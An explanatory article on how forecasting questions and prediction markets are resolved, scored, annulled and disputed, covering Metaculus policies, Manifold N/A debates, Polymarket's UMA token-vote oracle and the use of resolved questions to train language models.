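# Ambiguous, disputed and annulled resolutions of forecasting questions

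## What does it mean for a forecasting question to resolve?

A forecasting question is about a future event and comes with rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects probabilities on such questions from thousands of people and scores their forecasts. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi instead let people trade on the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of 30%. The resolution is the official decision on how a question came out. Without it, platforms cannot score forecasts and markets cannot reach settlement, which is the payout to holders of winning shares.

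Most resolutions are straightforward. In the rest, the wording does not fit what happened, nobody can establish the facts, or the people deciding get it wrong. Forecasters care about these cases because they can affect their track records and winnings. More recently, AI researchers have begun to care too, because they train language models on large collections of resolved questions.

### From draft to score

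One Metaculus question was "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" It is a binary question, with Yes and No as the only regular answers.

On Metaculus any user can draft a question, and moderators review it before it opens. The resolution criteria need the most care. These are the written rules for what counts as each outcome and which sources decide it. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, since forecasters agree to let that text determine their scores. For the unemployment question, good criteria would specify which published series counts, which month is the last one, and whether a rate of exactly 5.0% is "above" 5%. Even a short question can need detailed criteria. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1,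 2026. Its criteria counted only a written agreement signed by authorized representatives of both governments, excluded informal understandings and one-sided pauses, and required confirmation from official state sources or major international news outlets.

Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, each question has three dates. People can forecast, and revise as often as they like, from the open date until the close date. The resolution date is when the writer expects the answer to be known, and it is often a guess.

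At that point the resolver, which may be a person, committee, vote or program, resolves the question. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this. On Polymarket, a disputed case can end in a vote by holders of a crypto token, and in AI research the resolver is often another language model. The unemployment question was easy to resolve as No because the rate dropped below 5% before the deadline. The recorded answer is the question's label, usually stored as 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

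Scoring compares the forecast with the label. The best-known method is the Brier score, which comes from a paper on grading weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the answer is Yes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is No. The unemployment question resolved No, so that forecaster would have scored 0.49 on it. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

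The squaring looks arbitrary, but it does a job. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of Yes is *p* and reports *q*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report has the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it is strictly proper if, as here, no other report does equally well. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. Scoring by distance from the outcome without squaring it is not proper. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) includes an exercise to prove that, under that rule, anyone who thinks Yes more likely than No does best by reporting 100%. With the same 70% belief, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42,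 while a report of 100% has only 0.30.

Metaculus bases its scores on another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. When a question is resolved incorrectly, the forecasters who were most confident in the correct answer therefore lose the most points.

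### What can go wrong

People use "bad resolution" for at least five different things. An invented example of each:

- Wording with two reasonable readings: a question asks whether a bridge will open by June, and in May it opens to pedestrians but not to cars.
- Facts that stay unclear: a question asks who will hold a town on June 1, and on that day both armies announce that they hold it and no reporter can get in.
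- A broken assumption: a question depends on a ministry's August price survey, and the ministry abolishes the survey in July.
- A plain mistake by the resolver: the August figure is there for all to see, but the resolver reads July's row of the table.
- A dispute: a trader who bet on No challenges a Yes that was perfectly correct.

The wording of a question can prove unclear even when both sides act in good faith. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a friendly bet from 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. When the bet came due, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the meat away. The two sides appointed an arbiter, who remained unsure of the verdict after giving it. More information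 about the kitchen would not have helped, because the problem was the wording of the bet. In the case of the two armies, the wording is clear but the facts needed to resolve the question are missing. Metaculus annuls questions with the first problem, resolves those with the second as ambiguous, and scores neither.

The assumptions that fail tend to be ones nobody thought to write down. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports that one of its questions relied on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown. An assumption can also be false from the start. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would, before 2026, add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, but the feature already existed when the question opened.

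Mistakes are different again, since a careful resolver would have got the answer right. Another question from Bosse and colleagues was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list in the last months of 2025. Resolver programs built on the language model Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong because web searches found no such additions and the programs took that as a No. A lack of search results is good enough evidence that a war hasn't started, but not that names haven't been added to a sanctions database.

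A dispute is a formal challenge to a resolution, and it can accompany any of the other four troubles or none of them. On a market, the challenger may have money at stake, which is a reason to object even when the resolution is correct. A wrong resolution of an obscure question may draw no objection. The number of disputes can therefore be higher or lower than the number of errors.

A question can also disappoint in a way that fits none of these categories, when its criteria are clear but don't match what the asker wanted to know. Gil calls such a question misaligned and gives the example of a contract on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any, so the contract resolved No. Traders were furious. The resolution was correct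 under the criteria, though it is useless as a record of missile launches.

### Label noise and outcome luck

Two kinds of randomness get into a forecaster's score, and most arguments about bad resolutions turn on keeping them apart.

Label noise means labels that differ from what a careful reading of the criteria and the facts would give. By this definition, a resolver's mistake is label noise and the North Korean No is not. Unclear wording, unclear facts and broken assumptions lead to label noise if the resolver picks a Yes or No that the text and evidence do not support. If the resolver cancels the question instead, the label is missing rather than noisy.

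Outcome luck is the part of a correct label that is due to chance. Levy gives the example of rolling a fair die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but each roll either is a six or isn't. When a six comes up, the right forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score of 0. Over many rolls, the right forecast does better, averaging 0.14, while a forecaster who always says 100% averages 0.83.

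Bosse and colleagues write that each question yields only a single draw from the distribution the forecaster is trying to describe, and that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes a large number of questions. The arithmetic supports this. If events really happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% scores better on the three in ten questions that resolve No. The forecaster who says 70% scores better on average, but by only 0.01 per question, and it takes more than 300 independent questions before that gap is twice its standard error.

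Asking more questions gradually averages out luck in the outcomes, but not label noise. Suppose certain obscure events happen 30% of the time, but the resolver misses a third of them, so only 20% of the labels are Yes. A forecaster who says 30% is right about the events but will score worse on average than one who says 20%, however many questions are asked. The Brier score is still proper here, but it rewards forecasting the probability of a Yes label, which is now lower than the probability of the event.

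If a forecaster gives a question a 90% chance of resolving Yes and it resolves No, the forecast may have been bad, the forecaster may have been unlucky, or the question may have been resolved incorrectly. Nobody can tell which from a single score. Ruling out an incorrect resolution means going back to the criteria and the evidence.

### From resolution to reward

The same score can be used to train language models on outcomes. A model receives a question and evidence from before a chosen date, then states a probability. The outcome either comes later or is already known to the researchers and hidden from the model. A program then computes a reward, and training makes the reasoning behind well-rewarded forecasts more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score, −(*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's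 probability and *y* the label. The score is negated because training maximizes rewards and lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the label is Yes and −0.49 if it is No.

A common way to make the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and each answer gets its own reward. GRPO then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

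If four answers are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the label is Yes, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30, so training favors the 60% and 80% answers. If the label is No, the same rewards apply in reverse order and training favors the 20% and 40% answers. This training step is the same whether the No came from chance or from a resolver reading the wrong row.

Chance in how questions resolve can by itself harm the training of a small model. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded the first version for closeness to the true answer. For the second, Levy used the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100 rather than 0, and rewarded closeness to the number drawn. Levy rewarded the third only for correct formatting. After training, the first version got about 75%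 of answers right, the second about 65%, and the third about 67.5%, so the noisy feedback was usually worse than no feedback on the answers. Levy has since added that the thesis's results on outcome-based training are weakened by a normalizing step in standard GRPO that is now known to hurt calibration.

Models trained in larger efforts without that step do learn from outcomes. In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions with the Brier reward, and its Brier score on 965 unseen questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model forecast each event on several dates and score every forecast against the one eventual outcome, so 1,028 training events yield 3,965 forecasting tasks. A single wrong label therefore spoils about four tasks on average.

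In this kind of work, the resolver is often a program too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read later news and decide what happened, without seeing the forecasts. They discarded events it could not settle with high confidence. They argue that because the resolver never sees the forecasts, its errors "introduce noise" but give the model being trained no way to influence its own reward. The model indeed can't persuade the resolver, but if the resolver has a consistent bias, such as answering No when it finds no report of an event, the model can learn that bias from the labels.

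## When do platforms annul a question or call it ambiguous?

A resolver who can't justify either Yes or No may be able to leave the question unscored. Forecasting sites differ on when to do this, and forecasters disagree about whether it protects them or unfairly denies credit to those who were right.

Metaculus has unusually detailed rules. Its administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, because reports conflict or because nobody has published the information. They annul a question when the question itself is unclear, even though what happened is known. Either way, forecasting on the question stops.

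Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023. Before then it used "Ambiguous" for every question it couldn't otherwise resolve, so an older Ambiguous label doesn't show whether the problem lay in the facts or the wording. One example is Metaculus' *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022), a question about China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735 that ended as Ambiguous in November 2022. By contrast, Metaculus annulled casens' *When will Ukrainian ground forces enter Russia?* (2022) on May 30, 2023, which under the new rules implies that administrators blamed the question and not the reporting.

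### Metaculus' four reasons

Metaculus lists four common reasons for leaving a question unscored, but says that the list is incomplete and that some cases fit several reasons.

A lack of clear consensus about the facts is the only one of the four that leads to an Ambiguous resolution. War is an obvious source of such cases. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* drew 760 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 25%, and it resolved Ambiguous. Metaculus also had a side question on whether it would resolve that way. The 28 forecasters on the side question put the chance at 50%, and it resolved Yes.

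The other three reasons lead to annulment. A question is underspecified if something happens that its criteria don't cover. To prevent this, a writer would have to foresee every possible outcome, which is hard for the next month and nearly impossible for the next decade. Even an ordinary event can expose a gap. On Manifold, a site where users trade play money, one market was about whether the Miami Marlins would beat the New York Mets on a certain day. Bad weather postponed the game by a day. In the comments under Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user thought that neither Yes nor No was correct. Another saw no reason to cancel the market over a day's delay. The first replied that a day's delay can change the starting pitchers, so traders might have been betting on a different contest.

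Subverted assumptions are things the writer wrongly took for granted, such as that a data source would keep its methodology. The question about Facebook's news feed feature had this problem because the feature already existed. Metaculus doesn't annul a question for every such oversight, though. It gives the hypothetical example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The criteria might not exclude the 1945 detonations, but administrators would use common sense and read the question as being about the next one. They judged that the Facebook question was about the feature's first appearance, and no sensible reading could make it valid.

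The last reason is imbalanced outcomes, where one answer is much harder to establish than the other. Metaculus' *Will any remaining FTX depositor withdraw any amount of tradeable assets* was about whether customers of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX would get anything out before 2023. One documented withdrawal would be enough for a Yes, but a strict No would require ruling out every withdrawal, however small. The question resolved Ambiguous. Metaculus accepts questions that lean towards one answer if there is a clear way to reach both, but it objects to those with no clear way to reach No, which can realistically end only in Yes or annulment.

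Some annulments involve no failure. Metaculus' *Conditional on Russia attacking Ukraine with at least one nuclear weapon* (2022) was about whether Russia would use such a weapon on Kyiv before 2024. No nuclear attack happened, so Metaculus annulled the question in January 2024, as it does with any conditional question whose condition isn't met. A count of annulments therefore overstates the number of bad questions.

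The two labels also overlap. If a source stops publishing, Metaculus may call the question Ambiguous because the information is missing, or annul it because the question wrongly assumed the source would provide that information. Forecasters' scores are the same in both cases. The difference matters more to someone studying the records to find out whether the site needs better questions or better sources.

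### Fairness, and the repairs that come first

Metaculus' defense of unscored questions relies heavily on comparing resolution criteria to a legal contract. Suppose two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations. Whichever interpretation the resolver adopts, one of them is likely to get a poor score through no fault of their own. The forecasts are also poor information. Take the invented bridge from earlier, which opened to pedestrians but not to cars. If people who think pedestrians count say 90% and those who disagree say 20%, the combined forecast may fall in between and answer neither question.

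Administrators therefore resolve by the written text wherever a reasonable reading of it covers what happened. They normally consider only the resolution criteria, though the background section, which writers add for context, can matter in rare or older cases. If the two conflict, the criteria take precedence. Metaculus acknowledges that unscored questions are disappointing, and it has three ways of avoiding some of them.

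Administrators can clarify a question while it is open, but this can be unfair to forecasters who relied on the old wording and may lose points when the meaning shifts. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when the question hasn't been open long, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the new text fills a gap without changing the meaning much. Its writing guidelines strongly discourage changes after opening, and administrators typically record any changes in the question and its comments. If nobody raised a problem with the wording before the question closed, a later complaint has to meet a higher standard of evidence. This favors forecasters who report problems early over those who notice an ambiguity only when the question resolves against them.

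A platform can also repair a question by replacing its source. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* separates questions about what a source will do, such as when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, from questions that use a source only to establish the truth, such as whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA. Unless the question's author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes the question is about the truth. If administrators judge a source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to find an equivalent. The author can prevent this by writing that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

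This default doesn't quite fit the comparison with contracts, since a court wouldn't normally replace a named party just because another would do as well. But it does keep some questions from being annulled or called ambiguous. In the North Korean missile contract, the US Department of Defense never gave the confirmation that the rules required. Under Metaculus' default, an administrator would at least have had grounds to consider other evidence of the launch.

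Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it later finds that the resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. Question writers can also plan for a second resolution. For example, an election question might resolve on the first media call, to give forecasters quick feedback, and then re-resolve if the final count differs.

### Two other sites

Under the resolutions section of its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in September 2020, the crowd-forecasting site Good Judgment Open may consult outside subject experts or void a question if the outcome is seriously controversial or uncertain. The site makes the final decision. Like Metaculus, it voids conditional questions whose condition isn't met.

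The two sites differ in how much they settle in advance. Good Judgment Open deliberately words some questions loosely, especially those on military operations, where it prefers to ask in plain language whether troops will deploy or a city will fall. It argues that a question limited to one or two precise scenarios can miss the event people care about if that event happens some other way. It generally refuses to rule on hypothetical cases, so that its staff can judge the details once they are known. When it issues an official clarification, it adds a dated note to the question.

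Forecasters on such a question are partly predicting what the staff will decide. Good Judgment Open acknowledges this and suggests that people who want strict criteria choose its narrower questions. It is stricter than Metaculus about revised data. Unless a question specifies otherwise, it uses the first figures released and ignores later corrections. Forecasters get a final answer sooner, but it is sometimes a figure that the statisticians have since withdrawn.

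Manifold leaves most of these decisions to the market's creator. Its *Market details*, part of its older documentation, lists four options for creators: Yes, No, a percentage, or N/A. If a market resolves to 30%, a holder of 100 Yes shares gets 30 units of play money and a holder of 100 No shares gets 70. Resolving a market to N/A reverses every trade.

In 2022 Manifold did not enforce resolutions, and it advised traders who distrusted a creator to stay out of that person's markets. It has since moved partly away from this policy. Its *Guidance for running a market* tells creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable, and not to exploit loopholes in their own markets. Its rules on abandoned markets set out when other people may resolve them, provided the answer is obvious, and count a creator as active if they have bet, commented or opened a market in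 the past two weeks. Manifold also warns in its general FAQ that it may cancel markets that break its community guidelines, or overrule their resolutions.

Within those limits, creators can set their own policies. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi adopts a bookmaker's rules for sports questions and lets a technically correct reading win if the criteria are well specified and the result doesn't blatantly violate the question's intent. Zvi will also resolve some markets before the outcome is known, if the price is above 95% or below 5% and Zvi agrees with it. These early resolutions can differ from what eventually happens, which is a problem for anyone who later uses them as a record of outcomes.

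### The argument over annulling

The fullest case against annulment is the Manifold essay under which users were discussing the baseball game. The essay, by a user called dreev, calls N/A a last resort. One of its objections is that N/A takes away profits traders have already earned. For example, a trader might buy 100 Yes shares at 20 cents and sell them at 60 after other traders come to the same view, making the equivalent of $40 in play money and keeping no stake in the outcome. If the creator later resolves the question N/A, the site takes back the profit. According to dreev, this invariably surprises people. If traders expect it, they have less reason to put effort into getting the price right.

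The essay also describes how a market's creator could use an N/A resolution to cheat. The creator opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator collects. If they don't, the creator questions whether "aliens" was properly defined, lets the argument run, and then proposes N/A as the fair compromise, which refunds everyone's bets, including the creator's.

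Ordinary traders can try a milder version. A commenter on Manifold describes someone who notices an ambiguity in a market and, without asking about it, buys whichever side would pay more. If the creator reads the question the other way, the trader demands N/A. Another commenter pointed out that people avoid asking because the answer is public and somebody else may trade on it first. To dreev, a trader demanding N/A is a strong sign that the market shouldn't resolve N/A.

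Defenders of annulment have some good replies. One defender argues that creators often care about A versus B, not about some unlikely third event that would upset the comparison. Declaring in advance that the third event means N/A lets traders concentrate on that comparison, and dreev accepted this so long as the rule doesn't bias the price. Another defender points to horse racing, where bookmakers commonly void bets on a horse that doesn't run, because bettors want to predict which horse is fastest and care little about which will be withdrawn. When the horse Forte was scratched on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby, this defender thought a market on its winning should have been N/A. Another user thought it was plainly a No, since Forte didn't win. The case for voiding is weaker if the market opened long before the race, because whether the horse would start was then a real part of the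 uncertainty.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the text had a best reading. If it did, annulment takes a deserved gain from the person who read it closely and spares the person who didn't a loss. If two readings were equally good, the winner gained by guessing how the resolver would decide, so annulment takes away little that forecasting was meant to reward. Metaculus tries to keep annulment for the second case by following the text wherever possible. The cheating argument is also weaker on Metaculus than on Manifold, because a Metaculus author with a forecast at stake can't resolve the question. The lobbying argument still applies, since anyone facing a bad score would benefit from annulment.

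Manifold's percentage resolutions are a possible alternative to annulment. If an event partly happened, dreev suggests a judgment such as 75% Yes. In a comment on Manifold, dreev applies the same idea to markets whose creator vanishes without resolving them. Not knowing the answer is different from there being none, dreev argues, so moderators should resolve to the probability that the creator would have said Yes. They might use the market price from before anyone knew the creator had gone, because it is harder to manipulate.

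Resolving a question to a percentage preserves some of the gains and losses, but it doesn't end the dispute. A trader who is about to lose everything has as much reason to lobby for 50% as for a refund. If a question resolves to 75%, a later reader also can't tell whether the resolver thought the event three-quarters happened or was 75% confident that it fully happened.

### When the only possible answer is Yes

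Annulment is most harmful when its likelihood depends on the answer. Among 100 questions about separate events that each have a 10% chance of happening, about ten should resolve Yes. If the resolver annuls half the questions regardless of the answer, about five Yeses and 45 Noes remain, and 10% is still the right forecast. If the resolver keeps all ten Yeses but annuls half of the other 90, then 10 of the 55 scored questions are Yes, and a forecaster scores better with 18% than with 10%. If the resolver annuls all 90, every scored question is a Yes, and the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes about the events.

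If a question can resolve Yes or be annulled but can't resolve No, forecasters have an incentive to answer 100%. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because annulled questions aren't scored. A market can't prevent it either, because someone who buys Yes at 60 cents either collects a dollar or gets the 60 cents back, so nobody has a good reason to sell. This is why Metaculus thinks such a question creates bad incentives unless it is annulled. Administrators may therefore have to annul a question even when Yes seems defensible, which can look harsh. If they made exceptions in those cases, forecasters would learn to answer 100% on every question with this flaw.

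The rule of thumb in dreev's essay follows the same logic: N/A may be the fairest result if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one answer than under another. A Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election did not meet this condition. After Joe Biden dropped out, its format did not allow adding Kamala Harris as an option. According to a commenter, moderators decided to resolve N/A only if Harris won, and changed the title to inform traders. The market could then measure only Trump's chance of winning given that Harris didn't, which is higher than his overall chance. The commenter also recalled a proposal to cancel the market whoever won, because it had confused hundreds of people.

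Metaculus offers conditional questions in pairs, one assuming that some other question resolves Yes and one assuming that it resolves No, and annuls the one whose condition isn't met. These questions work because forecasters know about the condition from the start and give each probability on the assumption that its condition holds.

Conditional questions are harder to handle when the condition depends on the forecast itself. In dreev's example, someone opens a market on whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to resolve it N/A if the price persuades them not to buy one. A trader who puts the chance of happiness at 10% has little reason to push the price that low, because all bets are cancelled if the low price prevents the purchase. If the price recovers and the buyer is delighted with the headset, the trader loses. Pessimists therefore stay away, and the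 price is too high when a warning would be most useful.

The essay's suggested fix is to resolve to the market price if the purchase doesn't happen. Pessimists could then get paid, but someone with enough money could also hold the price at 1% and collect. dreev thinks few would dare, since the owner might buy the headset anyway and like it. A commenter preferred two markets, one on regretting the purchase and one on regretting not making it, with the market for the choice the owner doesn't make resolving N/A. The owner could then compare the two prices, but traders who bet on regret and so persuade the owner not to buy would still get only a refund on the purchase market.

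## How does a token vote settle a disputed market?

On Polymarket, holders of a crypto token usually decide the hardest cases, rather than administrators or market creators. Polymarket's markets run on a blockchain, where programs called smart contracts hold traders' money and pay it out by fixed rules. These programs can't observe events outside the blockchain, so they need an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the outcome. Most Polymarket markets use UMA, a protocol overseen by a foundation called Risk Labs.

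Some markets resolve without a token vote. Short-term markets on whether a crypto price will rise or fall resolve automatically from a price feed. On Polymarket US, company staff resolve the markets, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent guide to the site.

### From proposal to vote

UMA's oracle is "optimistic", meaning it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. Suppose Polymarket has a market on the invented bridge from earlier, and someone proposes Yes when the bridge opens to pedestrians in May. According to Polymarket, a proposer typically posts a bond of $750. If nobody objects within two hours, Yes becomes final and holders of Yes shares can collect $1 each. The proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, which PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2.

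A proposer who is wrong or too early can lose the whole bond. If other people catch every mistake, proposing is profitable only for someone who is wrong less than once in 376 attempts. If nobody catches a wrong proposal, it becomes final.

The two-hour window can vary. UMA gives 15 minutes as a safe minimum for an ordinary sports result. Risk Labs also reviews proposals automatically and extends the window for those it flags, until its review team ends the extension.

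Anyone can dispute a proposal by posting a bond equal to the proposer's. A disputer who wins gets their bond back plus $375, which is half of the proposer's bond. Someone with no shares in the market can therefore expect to profit only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. But a trader with 10,000 No shares that a proposal is about to make worthless stands to gain $10,000 from overturning it, so a final-round dispute is worthwhile even with a 7% chance of success.

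The first dispute opens a second request with the same rules instead of sending the market to a vote, and from then on the market's outcome depends only on the new request. UMA designed this reset so that one careless proposal wouldn't hold up a market for days. Token holders still vote on the first request to decide who gets the bonds, but that result doesn't affect the market, as OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records and found that the median wait for a second proposal after a reset was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the type of contract.

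If someone disputes the second proposal too, the token vote decides the market. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate on the chat platform Discord and about 48 hours for voting. It estimates that a disputed resolution takes four to six days in all.

### Who may propose

In August 2025 UMA approved a change that let Polymarket restrict resolution proposals to a list of approved addresses, although Polymarket's documentation says anyone can propose a resolution. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, which belonged to employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. The list had grown to 177 addresses by November 2025.

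The entry requirements are now lower. An address needs at least five proposals in the past six months, and its accuracy must still be above 95%. Newcomers can build a record on requests that don't enforce the list, and anyone can still dispute a proposal.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of markets could explain part of the drop. Critics quoted by The Block saw the list as a step towards centralization and argued that clearer market rules would do more to prevent disputes.

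### How the votes count

To vote, token holders first stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's voting contract. Each staked token counts equally, so someone who stakes a million tokens has a thousand times the voting weight of someone who stakes a thousand.

Voting has two stages of 24 hours each. Voters submit encrypted answers in the first stage and reveal them in the second. Unrevealed answers don't count. UMA hides the votes at first so that lazy voters can't copy others and dishonest ones find it harder to coordinate, though a group can still agree on an answer in a private chat.

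An answer wins only if at least 5 million tokens are cast in total and at least 65% of all staked tokens are cast for that answer. Staked tokens that aren't cast still count towards the staked total, so if holders cast only 80% of the stake, the winning answer needs about 81% of the votes. Holders of just over 35% of the stake can therefore block any answer, but they can't impose their own. If a vote falls short, it moves to the next round.

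Stakers earn new tokens at a rate of about 17% a year, before any penalties. They lose 0.1% of their stake for each vote they miss or cast against the majority, and the voters in the majority share these penalties in proportion to their stakes. If voters holding 80% of the stake form the majority, a voter with 10,000 tokens gains 2.5 tokens for being among them, or loses 10 for voting differently or not voting. The contract treats the majority's answer as correct and has no independent way to check it, though UMA describes these gains as rewards for accurate votes.

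### The four possible answers

On an ordinary Yes/No market, voters choose from these answers:

| Answer | Value reported by the oracle | Yes share pays | No share pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | $1 | $0 |
| No | 0 | $0 | $1 |
| Unknown (50-50) | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Too early | A special code | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

The 50-50 answer is for questions that nobody can answer even after the deadline, and for cancelled games if the rules provide for it. It is the closest thing in this system to an annulment, but it doesn't refund traders. Someone who bought Yes at 90 cents loses 40 cents a share, and someone who bought No at 10 cents gains 40 cents. Manifold's N/A would give both their money back.

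A "too early" result rejects the proposal and keeps the market open for another one. UMA illustrates the difference between "too early" and 50-50 with the question "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?" The answer should be "too early" if the question is asked on January 5, and 50-50 if it is asked on January 7, because no later information will settle it.

Voters judge a proposal by what was true when the proposer made it. If someone names the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends, the right vote is "too early", even if the Eagles go on to win. In the bridge market, a proposal of No in May would be too early because the bridge could still open to cars before the deadline. UMA said in 2025 that more than 80% of disputes were about timing, so many disputes are about when to resolve a market rather than what happened.

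### What would it cost to buy a verdict?

UMA's defense against corruption is economic. An attacker needs enough tokens to control the vote. If the attacker then forces through a false answer, people lose faith in UMA and its token loses value. Unstaking takes seven days, so the attacker can't sell before the price falls. The attack is unprofitable as long as this loss is larger than the winnings from the market. In symbols, it pays only if

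*G* > *N* × *P* × *d*,

where *G* is the profit from the market, *N* the number of tokens the attacker needs, *P* the price paid for each and *d* the fraction of their value lost afterwards.

UMA publishes enough to estimate *N*. It issues 0.18 new tokens per second to stakers, or about 5.7 million a year. If that gives them a return of 17%, they must have staked about 33 million tokens. Controlling 65% of those takes about 21.5 million, assuming the attacker buys them from existing stakers. An attacker who instead adds tokens to the 33 million already staked also enlarges the total, and so needs about 61 million.

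Suppose tokens cost $1 each and the attacker's buying doesn't push up the price. The attacker spends $21.5 million on tokens and $2 million on 20 million shares that should end up worthless. If the false answer wins, the shares pay $20 million, a profit of $18 million. If the token then falls to zero, the attacker loses $3.5 million overall. If it falls by only half, the attacker makes about $7 million. With 61 million newly staked tokens, the attacker would lose money in both cases.

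The sums at stake can be much larger than in this example. Dina (2026) describes a disputed market in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. If the $345 million is trading volume, it counts a share every time it is sold, so an attacker could win far less. But an attacker who controls a voting round can falsify the outcomes of several disputes at once. UMA accepts that its token must become more valuable as more money depends on it, and says it may charge fees and use them to buy tokens.

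### Where the argument weakens

UMA's documentation sometimes states that an attacker needs 65% of all UMA tokens. The voting rule counts only staked tokens, so an attacker needs fewer whenever some holders don't stake. Low participation therefore helps an attacker when holders don't stake, but mostly causes delay when they stake and don't vote.

The argument also depends heavily on how far the token's price would fall after an attack. UMA concedes that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something. The price would likely fall most after a blatant lie, such as naming the wrong winner of a presidential election. In the bridge market, each answer has sensible defenders, so many people would accept either verdict and the price might barely move. The economic defense is therefore weakest for ambiguous questions, the ones most likely to need a vote.

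An attacker may not need to buy many tokens. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that concentrated voting power or low engagement could let a small group sway results. In most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Concentration isn't entirely bad for security, since the largest holders also lose the most if UMA's reputation collapses. But a handful of people can come close to deciding a case, and most voters are anonymous.

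Voters can also bet on the markets they judge. In the same analysis, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome in nearly a fifth of disputes over a year. The penalty for voting against the majority is small by comparison. At $1 a token, a voter with 100,000 tokens risks $100. If that voter also holds shares that would pay $50,000, a dishonest vote is worthwhile when it raises the chance of that payout by more than 0.2 percentage points. UMA acknowledges that penalties this small aren't the main protection, and relies on voters' interest in the token's value.

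Even voters with no bets on the market have a reason to ignore their own reading of the rules, because the system pays them for agreeing with the majority. Suppose the voter with 10,000 tokens is sure that the rules support Yes, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote No. With the gains and penalties from the earlier example, the voter expects to lose 6.25 tokens by voting Yes and 1.25 by voting No.

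UMA argues that the truth is a Schelling point, the option people pick when they can't communicate and each expects the others to pick it too. This is convincing for the winner of a football match, but less so for the bridge, where the most predictable answer might be the one favored by a well-known voter or by the market price. Voters can see both, since they discuss cases openly on Discord. UMA warns them that some commenters are trying to influence votes for profit, and suggests checking the market odds and doing extra research before voting against a strong favorite. But traders set those odds partly by guessing how the vote will go, so voters and traders can end up following each other.

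### Precedent and the "spirit of the market"

Voters need to predict one another's votes, so they have developed conventions that the written rules don't cover. PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents* collects many of them. The guide has no official force and gives priority to each market's own criteria.

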